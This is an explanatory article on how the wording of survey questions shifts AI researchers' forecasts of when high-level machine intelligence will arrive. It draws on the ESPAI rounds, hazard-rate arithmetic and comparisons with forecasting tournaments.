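# How the framing of survey questions changes expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive

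## What surveys of AGI timelines ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely refers to AI that can match people across the whole range of their work. No established method exists for predicting when developers will build it. One common approach is to ask AI researchers, who know the technology at first hand, for numerical forecasts. Academics and research groups have run such surveys for more than a decade. The years that researchers forecast depend heavily on how the organizers frame the question.

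For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years would pass before HLMI became 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The rest estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, while the second group's median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

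These results are inconsistent. If the median researcher puts the 50% date 40 years away, then half of all researchers give HLMI at least a 50% chance of existing by then, so the median probability for that date should be near 50%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more optimistic by chance, and the gap ran in the same direction for most other milestones in the survey.

### Forecasts as curves

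Both versions of the question are meant to elicit the same curve, which gives the probability that HLMI has arrived by each future date. This is called the *cumulative probability*. It can never fall as the date moves later, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The *median year* is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The numbers below are for an invented forecaster.

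| Years from now | Cumulative probability | Chance it has not happened yet | Average hazard rate per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.0% (since today) |
| 20 | 30% | 70% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 65% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 75% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 80 | 90% | 10% | 3.0% |

This forecaster's median forecast is 30 years away. The cumulative probability rises by 20 percentage points between years 20 and 30 but by only 10 points between years 40 and 50, even though the hazard rate is 3.3% a year in both decades. The later decade adds less because the probability that AGI has not yet arrived is already lower when it begins. That probability falls from 70% to 50% in the earlier decade and from 35% to 25% in the later one, which is the same proportional drop. A flattening curve therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster expects progress to slow down.

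If a survey asked how many years it would take for AGI's arrival to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, a hypothetical forecaster might answer 10, 30 and 80 years. If it instead asked for the probability of AGI within 10, 20 and 50 years, the same person would answer 10%, 30% and 75%. All six answers lie on one curve, so an analyst could reconstruct roughly the same forecast from either set. The choice of question would make no difference for someone with a settled view and no trouble with arithmetic.

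The same arithmetic shows how far apart the 2016 answers were. The researchers who gave probabilities had medians of 1% for 10 years, 10% for 20 years and 30% for 40 years. This implies a hazard rate of about 1.2% per year between years 20 and 40. If that rate then stayed level, the probability would reach 50% after roughly 67 years, compared with the 40 years that the other researchers gave. This estimate is rough because it treats three separate medians as one person's forecast.

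### The wording of the questions

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the exact wording used in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Everyone who received the HLMI question first read the same definition, which says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any way in which being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a jury member. The definition ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and similar catastrophes from the forecast.

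The questionnaire then split into two forms. The *fixed-probabilities form* read "How many years until you expect", followed by blanks for a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The *fixed-years form* read "How likely is it that HLMI exists", followed by blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a typo. AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years, as it did for the other milestones. The typo makes the opening comparison unusually direct, because 40 years was also the median answer to the 50% question in the fixed-probabilities form.

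A separate set of respondents received a question about occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable when it is feasible to build unaided machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, again leaving aside the advantages of being human. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The fixed-probabilities version asked "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor", with blanks for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The fixed-years version asked how likely FAOL was to happen within 10, 20 and 50 years.

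The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". The FAOL question has no clause about scientific activity continuing undisturbed, and it comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, which they named themselves. Forecasts for FAOL are decades later than forecasts for HLMI.

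Neither question uses the term AGI. HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI often is in ordinary use, since a machine that could do every task but cost more than a human worker would not qualify as HLMI. On a plain reading, "every task" also includes manual work. A person can therefore consistently expect AGI in ten years and HLMI in thirty.

The survey also asked about narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. A task counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if the lab chose to. Here too, each respondent answered in one of the two forms, for four tasks drawn at random.

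AI Impacts also estimated dates indirectly, using a method borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. Respondents said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If a subfield had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, it would need another 40 at the same pace. Hanson had found that this method gave much longer timelines than a direct question.

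### Who has asked, and whom

The fixed-probabilities form is the older of the two. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported polls in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts modeled its HLMI question on theirs but tightened the definition, partly because it worried that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. In the earlier surveys known to AI Impacts, the median dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2035 to 2050. Its own respondents, answering in the same form, gave 2057. The new definition may account for some or all of the later date, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether researchers had become more cautious.

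ESPAI has since become the main series. Its questions have stayed almost identical over four rounds, so it is the best record of how researchers' forecasts have changed.

| ESPAI round | Respondents | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the HLMI years for the first three rounds. Its figure for 2022 is 2060, while AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave 2059, because of small changes to the code and data cleaning. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the HLMI year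 of 2042.

The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 almost entirely because six years had passed. The date shifted much more in the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. AI Impacts also widened its pool in 2023, from researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) to those who had published at six venues. That change might have shifted the forecast by itself, but Grace and colleagues checked and found no notable effect on opinion.

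AI Impacts calculates the headline years by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves, with equal weight for the two forms of the question, rather than by taking the median of the answers. This is why the 2016 headline is 45 years when the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form was 40. Every year in the table combines the two ways of asking, and a survey that used only one of them would have produced a different number.

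Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on FAOL. AI Impacts assigns questions at random but, to avoid confusing people, keeps each person in either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities form for the whole survey. Nobody answers the same question in both forms, so researchers can compare the forecasts of two similar groups but not one person's forecasts under the two forms.

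The samples are large, though most of the people invited do not take part. Grace, in *FAQ*, gives a response rate of 15% for 2023, from about 20,000 invitations, and says the 2016 rate was somewhat higher. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left the 1,580 respondents. To keep the sample from tilting toward people with strong views, AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Few people drop out once they have begun, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

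The sample is still somewhat unbalanced. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so more responses from them would probably have made the headline forecast earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A higher response rate would not fix this if optimists are more likely to enter the field.

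All of these biases affect how well the headline year represents expert opinion in general. They matter much less for the comparison between the two forms, because random assignment spreads each kind of respondent evenly across both.

Two other projects recruit forecasters as well as AI specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes and AI milestones, then debated in teams and revised their numbers. Most of the questions used the fixed-years framing, asking for probabilities by set dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2100.

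The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month, LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it and what effects it will have (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Many of its questions are about milestones that an outsider can check within a few years. One question from spring 2026 asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation group METR. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

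## Asking for probabilities by date gives later forecasts than asking for dates

The mismatch in the 2016 answers on HLMI appeared again in 2022 and 2023 with new respondents. Whether it is a real contradiction depends on how the medians of two groups should compare when each group answers only one form of the question.

### Why the two sets of medians should agree

Let T be the number of years until the cumulative probability in a person's settled forecast reaches 50%, and let P(t) be the probability they give for AGI arriving within t years. Because a cumulative probability never falls, T is at most t exactly when P(t) is at least 50%. For example, someone whose 50% date is 15 years away must give at least a 50% probability of arrival within 20 years, while someone whose 50% date is 30 years away must give less than 50% for the same 20 years.

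In a whole population, then, the people whose 50% date falls within t years are the same people who give a probability of at least 50% for t years, so the median date and the median probability have to match. The same reasoning applies to the 10% and 90% dates, so the six medians that a survey collects from the two forms should all lie on one rising curve. It also applies to shares of the population other than half. If 85% of people put their 50% date in or before 2043, then 85% should give a probability of at least 50% for 2043.

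In an invented example, three forecasters give dates 8, 20 and 150 years away for a 50% chance of AGI, and their probabilities that it arrives within 20 years are 85%, 50% and 5%. The median date is 20 years away and the median probability for 20 years is 50%, so the medians match. If the most skeptical forecaster's date moved from 150 years away to a million, neither median would change, but the average date would go from about 59 years away to more than 300,000.

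*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 ESPAI data and uses the same property to combine many people's forecasts. Taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each year.

The two groups in each survey were randomly assigned, so they differ only by chance, and their medians would fall close to one curve if the wording made no difference.

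### The 2016 medians

AI Impacts published the median answers to both forms of the question for HLMI, for full automation of labor, and for the occupations that came before full automation in the questionnaire.

| Milestone | Years until 10% likely | Years until 50% likely | Years until 90% likely | Probability within 10 years | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
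| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |

The two forms can be compared directly where a median date from the fixed-probabilities form is also one of the dates in the fixed-years form. The table has nine such cases, and the fixed-years group gave the lower probability in eight. For surgeons, the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% date 50 years away, while the fixed-years group's median probability at 50 years was 50%. For AI researchers at 50 years, the fixed-probabilities group gave 50% and the fixed-years group gave 10%. In the remaining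 case, both groups gave a 50% chance that truck drivers would be automatable within ten years, but for the same job at 20 years, the fixed-probabilities group gave 90% and the fixed-years group gave 75%.

The gap also appears in the survey's 32 narrow tasks, most of which, like playing Angry Birds or assembling a LEGO set, are less likely to provoke strong feelings than the automation of whole professions. For 28 of the tasks, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form put the 90% date at 20 years or sooner. If the two forms agreed, the fixed-years median for 20 years would have been at least 90% for all 28, but it was that high for only seven. The fixed-probabilities group thought that AI would be 90% likely to fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee within ten years, while the fixed-years group gave 55% for the same date. For telephone banking, the figures were 90% and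 40%. The largest discrepancy was over beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. The fixed-probabilities group put the 90% date 19.5 years away, while the fixed-years group gave a 25% chance for 20 years.

Two tasks showed the opposite pattern. The fixed-years group was more optimistic about transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, giving a 65% chance within ten years where the other group's medians implied 50%. It was also slightly more optimistic about translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. These exceptions deserve little weight because the samples were small. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports that between 24 and 52 people answered each task question, split between the two forms of the question.

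AI Impacts saw the effect before any researcher took the survey, when it tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. AI Impacts (2017) reports that these workers, like the experts surveyed afterward, consistently gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities by a given year. The organization published no figures from this pretest, so the size of the gap cannot be compared with the researchers' gap. Mechanical Turk workers mostly have no stake in machine learning and no professional view of its prospects, so the effect does not seem to depend on expertise in AI.

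### The later rounds

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 29 years among people who gave years and 46 years among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues found corresponding figures of 17 and 34 years in 2023.

| Round | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years (2051) | 46 years (2068) | 17 years |
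| 2023 | 17 years (2040) | 34 years (2057) | 17 years |

Forecasts from both forms of the question moved 11 calendar years earlier between the two rounds. This suggests that ESPAI can track changes in opinion with either form, but it is less reliable as a guide to the date itself. The choice between two logically equivalent questions changed the forecast more than the year between rounds did, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that year. It also made more difference than whether researchers had studied in Asia, which was associated with an 11-year gap.

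The gap stayed at 17 years while both forecasts became shorter, so it grew in proportion to them. The fixed-years forecast was about 1.6 times as long as the fixed-probabilities forecast in 2022 and twice as long in 2023. Two survey rounds are too few to tell whether the effect is better described as a number of years or as a multiple.

AI Impacts does not appear to have published separate figures for the two forms in the 2024 round. It also regards much of the data from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), as not directly comparable with the other rounds, because that survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. The 2019 survey is still useful for studying how people change their minds, since it went back to people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them individually.

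The aggregates above come from curves that analysts fit to each person's answers, so part of the gap could in principle be a product of the fitting. The raw answers rule this out as the main cause. Adamczewski's reanalysis gives them for 2023, with the 15th and 85th percentiles as well as the median. (The 15th percentile is the answer that 15% of respondents fall at or below.)

| HLMI question, 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
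|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until 50% likely | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until 90% likely | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Probability within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The survey kept the accidental 40-year date from 2016 so that its rounds would stay comparable. The two groups' answers conflict most clearly at 20 years. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group said HLMI would be 50% likely within 20 years, so the median probability for 20 years should be 50% or more. The other group's median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The forecasts for a 10% chance also differ by a factor of two, at five years for the fixed-probabilities group and ten for the other.

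The outer columns show the gap among both pessimists and optimists. The most pessimistic respondents are those who gave the latest dates in one form or the lowest probabilities in the other. At the 85th percentile of dates, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance after 20 years, while at the 15th percentile of probabilities, the fixed-years group reached 10% only after 40. The gap is smaller among optimists. The earliest 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date within seven years, while the corresponding answer in the fixed-years group was 50% within ten years.

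For full automation of labor, the 2023 medians can be compared only at the 10% level, where the gap is smaller. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70, while the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

### Retail salespeople in 2043

HLMI is remote and somewhat abstract. Adamczewski shows the two sets of answers side by side for retail salesperson, an occupation most people can picture more clearly.

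In the 2023 survey, the fixed-years group gave probabilities of arrival by 2033, 2043 and 2073. The median answer for 2043 was 50%.

In the fixed-probabilities group, a 50% chance by 2043 was an unusually late forecast. When asked for the year in which automation would become 50% likely, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. By the counting argument, about 85% of the fixed-years group should then have given at least a 50% chance for 2043, but that group's median answer was 50%.

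The two forms differ more for distant dates. In the fixed-years form, the median probability for 2073 was 90%. In the fixed-probabilities form, even the respondent at the 85th percentile put the 90% date well before 2073, so the median answer from the fixed-years group would have been among the most skeptical in the fixed-probabilities group.

Respondents within each group also disagreed widely. The middle half of answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% from 10% to 98%. More than a quarter of respondents gave 100% for 2073. The effect of the wording is large enough to see despite this variation, but it does not explain most of the differences between researchers.

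### Noise, skewed answers and different people

The 2016 data on their own are weak evidence that the gap was more than an accident of sampling. Grace and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, ran a regression on each person's median time to HLMI that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the region of the first degree. People who got the fixed-probabilities form gave times about 29% shorter than similar people who got the fixed-years form. The p-value was 0.044, so a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the form had no effect. Region had a much larger influence in the same regression.

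The many other milestones add less support than they appear to, because each respondent answers the whole questionnaire in one form. A group that happened to contain more optimists would give more optimistic forecasts for surgeons, laundry and Go all at once. The 2022 and 2023 rounds are better evidence because each randomly split respondents again and found a gap in the same direction. AI Impacts called the evidence for the effect "modest" when it had only the 2016 survey and the pretest.

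The later samples are also much larger. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities form and 837 in the fixed-years form. The retail example allows a rough check of whether chance could explain the gap between the two forms. At most 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date after 2043, so if the framing made no difference, at most about 15% of the other group should have given less than 50% for that year. At least a quarter gave 30% or less, a difference of at least ten percentage points. If the 774 people who received the occupation questions were split about evenly, the standard error of that difference is about three points, which makes chance a poor explanation. This calculation is deliberately cautious, because many people answer in round numbers and the exact share below 50% is not known.

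Another objection is that the answers are skewed, and they are. Some people expect a milestone never to arrive, and ESPAI lets them write "never" in the fixed-probabilities form. In 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years. The mean time until HLMI is 90% likely was therefore about 457,000 years, a figure that only four such answers out of 875 are enough to produce. In the fixed-years form, the lowest answer those four people could give is 0%, which barely moves an average. Comparing mean years with mean probabilities would therefore be meaningless, and would even make the fixed-probabilities form appear to give later forecasts.

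Medians do not have this problem. A respondent who answers "never" counts as one person on the late side of the median date, just as a respondent who answers 0% counts as one person on the low side of the median probability. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution, even if opinion is skewed or split into two camps, so skew cannot explain why the median probability for 20 years was 30% and not 50%.

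The remaining possibility is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Random assignment rules this out at the start, but the groups could still have become different if one form drove away people with particular views. This could have had only a small effect, because so few people dropped out or skipped questions. People most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about the number of years until AI researchers would be automatable, but Grace points out that 90% of those who saw it answered.

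Data cleaning could also make the two groups' forecasts differ. In 2023 Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers in which the probability fell as the date moved later, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100 and the same person had made the first mistake elsewhere. These mistakes are easiest to make in the fixed-years form, where people write the probabilities themselves. If the people who made them tended to give unusually early forecasts, removing their answers would have made the fixed-years forecasts too late.

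The two exclusions are too small to matter much. They cover about 4% of all the milestone answers, or under 8% of the fixed-years answers if every excluded answer came from that form. Even if the HLMI question lost the same share, and everyone removed would have given a very high probability, putting them back would move the median up only to what is now the 54th percentile. For 20 years, the 50th percentile is 30% and the 85th is 75%, so the new median would still be well below 50%.

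### A survey that found no gap

The pattern does not extend to every question about future AI. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Their survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), also split respondents between the two forms of the question. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the median forecasts from the two forms (p = 0.88).

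The raw medians fit that result for 2100 but not for the near term. Among the AI researchers, the fixed-years group gave 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The fixed-probabilities group gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years group therefore gave a lower probability for 2100, 70% against 90%. But it gave a higher one for 2034, since a straight line between the other group's 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2050 passes through 18% in that year. The public's answers follow the same pattern. Their fixed-years medians were 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the fixed-probabilities group gave 2075 as the year for 90%.

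Part of the disagreement at high probabilities may come from the answer options. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities form could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Someone with that view could not give more than a 75% chance that it will happen by any year, so no year would be a correct answer to the 90% question. ESPAI respondents could write "never", and the gap in that survey already appears at 10% and 50%.

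This restriction should have pushed the fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier and so helped to produce the familiar gap. The comparison of individual forecasts found no gap, which makes the survey a counterexample. The survey differs from ESPAI in several ways, including the subject, the mix of respondents and the long jump from 2034 to 2100, and it was not designed to separate the effects of these differences. Its result is a good reason not to treat the 17-year gap as a correction for any forecast about AI.

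### No agreed winner

The organizers of ESPAI have never claimed to know which form gives the better forecast. In the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier forecasting research had also found differences between the two forms, but they found no clear guidance in it on which is more accurate. They say again in their preprint on the 2023 survey that they do not know. The 2023 headline year of 2047 is a compromise between 2040, from asking for dates, and 2057, from asking for probabilities by date.

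## How one person's answers for 10, 20 and 50 years can contradict each other

Nobody in ESPAI answers both forms of a question, but each respondent to the fixed-years form gives three probabilities for the same milestone, which an analyst can check against each other.

A respondent who gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 50 is breaking the rules of probability, because an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. Someone with sensible beliefs can still give such answers by misreading the three dates as separate periods and splitting the probability between them. Other answers break no rule but imply a strange course of events. Someone who gives 10%, 11% and 90% is predicting that HLMI almost certainly won't arrive in the second decade but very probably will in the three decades after it.

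### Falling probabilities and separate periods

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,778 participants (7%) gave a lower probability for a later date in at least one question. The count covers both forms, since people answering the fixed-probabilities form can make the same mistake by putting the 90% date before the 50% date. About half of the participants received the fixed-years form, so if all 196 had been in that group, they would have made up 14% of it.

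One contradictory set of answers was enough to put a participant among the 196. Each participant forecast four tasks, and those who also received the occupation questions forecast six more milestones, so someone could give nine sensible sets of answers and still be counted because of a typing error in the tenth. The count therefore doesn't mean that 196 people misunderstood cumulative probability.

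The test also misses many people who may have misunderstood the question. A forecaster might believe that AGI is 10% likely within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 75% within 50. If this person thinks the question is about separate periods, the answers will be 10% for the first ten years, 20% for the next ten and 45% for the last thirty. These numbers rise, so they pass the test. An analyst who reads them as cumulative probabilities will conclude that the forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving within 50 years, when the forecaster's actual figure is 75%.

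People who misread the question and split the probability between the three periods are more likely to give falling answers if they expect AGI soon. They might answer 50%, 30% and 15%, for example. Removing falling answers is therefore more likely to exclude optimists who misread the question than pessimists who did. An unknown number of misread answers remain, and they look like late forecasts.

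Some people may treat the three dates as the only options and so make their answers add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues looked for such totals only among the 196 people who had given lower probabilities for later dates, and report that seven of them had given fixed-years answers that summed to 100%. They did not check the other 2,582 participants, so we can't tell from this count how common the misreading was.

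A total of 100% does not prove a misreading either, since someone who gives 10%, 30% and 60% may mean exactly that. If people answered only in multiples of ten, they could choose among 286 sets of three probabilities that never fall over time, and 14 of those sets add up to 100%. If every set were equally common, about 5% of coherent answers would reach that total by coincidence. Requiring a second sign of confusion before excluding an answer, as Grace and colleagues did, keeps these coherent answers but also keeps some that people gave in error.

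### The hazard-rate check

When the three probabilities do rise, the hazard rate shows how fast the respondent expects things to happen in each period:

hazard rate = ln[(1 − earlier probability) / (1 − later probability)] / years between the two dates

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and 1 minus the probability is the chance that the event has not happened. If the hazard rate *h* is steady, that chance is multiplied by e^(−*h*) each year, and solving for *h* gives the formula. The hazard rate is slightly higher than the chance per year (a 5% rate means a 4.9% chance over one year), but the difference is negligible for numbers this small. For the period that starts today, the earlier probability is zero.

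In 2023 the median answers to the HLMI question in the fixed-years form were 10%, 30% and 50%.

| Period | Calculation | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today to year 10 | ln(1.00 / 0.90) / 10 | 1.1% |
| Year 10 to year 20 | ln(0.90 / 0.70) / 10 | 2.5% |
| Year 20 to year 40 | ln(0.70 / 0.50) / 20 | 1.7% |

A person who held this view would think that the chance of a breakthrough in any given year more than doubles in the 2030s and then drops by a third. That is unusual but defensible. The person might think that current research has a good chance of succeeding within 20 years, and that if it fails, the problem must be harder than it looked. The answers from the respondent who gave 10%, 11% and 90% for 10, 20 and 50 years are harder to defend. They imply yearly rates of 1.1%, then 0.1%, then 7.3%, and it is difficult to think of a reason why the chance should nearly vanish for a decade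 and then rise more than sixtyfold.

In the fixed-probabilities form, the medians were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which gives hazard rates of 2.1%, 3.9% and 5.4%. The rate keeps rising in this form but rises and then falls in the other, even though respondents were randomly assigned to the two forms. Because the form of the question affects the shape of the curve as well as the forecast date, neither set of medians is good evidence that researchers expect AI progress to slow down or speed up in the 2040s.

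### Group medians can describe nobody

All of these calculations treat a row of medians as one person's answers. But the median for each date can come from a different respondent, as with these three invented forecasters.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Hazard rates per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 15% | 90% | 1.1%, 0.6%, 10.7% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 30% | 40% | 0.5%, 3.1%, 0.8% |
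| Forecaster C | 40% | 45% | 50% | 5.1%, 0.9%, 0.5% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.1%, 2.5%, 1.7% |

The medians match the 2023 survey exactly, but A expects the chance per year to rise sharply late in the period, while C expects it to fall throughout. Only B shares the group's pattern, and B's version is much more extreme.

Adamczewski reports that the mean answers in the fixed-years form were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%, which imply nearly level rates of 2.0%, 2.2% and 1.8% a year. The same people's answers thus show either a clear peak in the second decade or hardly any change, depending on how they are summarized. Adamczewski also warns that a phrase like "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since it can be applied to years that no respondent had to consider. An analyst would have to run the hazard-rate check on each person's answers to find out whether individual researchers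 hold odd views about the path of progress.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They could revise their answers until October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers. It also lists forecasts for the same three years that the forecasting group Samotsvety made in January 2023. Samotsvety instead defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which a skilled human judge with access to experts tries to expose the machine.

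The hazard rates below count 2030 as eight years away.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate to 2030 | Rate 2030–2050 | Rate 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Samotsvety | 31% | 63% | 81% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

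The superforecasters and Samotsvety give similar probabilities of AGI by 2100, at 75% and 81%, but their forecasts imply opposite trends in the chance per year. For the superforecasters, it starts close to zero and grows for the rest of the century, while for Samotsvety it is highest now and falls by more than two thirds.

A rising rate makes sense for someone who thinks important pieces are still missing. Hadshar quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" model estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of such AI in the next few years, because developers might still lack suitable datasets or have to finish safety testing and satisfy regulators. She expected it to understate the chance in the long run, because by then researchers might have found an entirely different route.

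A falling rate makes sense for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI is close, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, and that it is far off, with a rate of 1%. The combined rate today is 5.5%. Twenty years without AGI would be strong evidence that the problem is hard, and the rate would fall to 2.3%. After 40 years it would be 1.2%. The rate would fall this way even if technical progress never slowed. The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members each expect a steady rate but disagree about what it is. The average of their curves has a falling rate.

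The hazard-rate check therefore can't show whether the superforecasters or Samotsvety had the better forecast, but it does show what each would have to defend. The superforecasters' rate between 2030 and 2050 is about nine times their rate before 2030, although much of that jump depends on their median of 1% for 2030. If that median had been 3%, the early rate would have tripled and the later ones would have barely changed. The third row should carry almost no weight, because it gives the median answer of only five AI experts for each date.

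The tournament's follow-up survey produced a clearer contradiction. Between November 2022 and February 2023, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow to more than 115% of its previous peak in some year by 2100. They also estimated the probability, by 2070, of "transformative AI", which the survey defined as the same growth.

| Group | Event by 2070, under the name "transformative AI" | Event by 2100, described as economic growth |
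|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78 people) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only (23) | 15% | 5% |

In all three groups, the median probability was lower for 2100 than for 2070. If everyone in a group had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 could not have been lower. Equal numbers of people answered the two questions in each group, so they were almost certainly the same people, and at least some of them must have contradicted themselves. They may have responded to the name "transformative AI" and overlooked its definition. The contradiction would have been easier to notice if the two dates had appeared side by side in one question, as the dates do in ESPAI.

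### Too little attention to the length of the period

People can also misjudge how much difference a longer period makes. *Cognitive Biases*, a chapter of notes for a forecasting course, has students estimate the chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area, first for the next month and then for the next year. A student who says 15% for the month implies an 85% chance of no earthquake. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of a year without one is 0.85^12, or 14%, so the answer for the year should be 86%. Many people would give a much lower number if they considered the year on its own.

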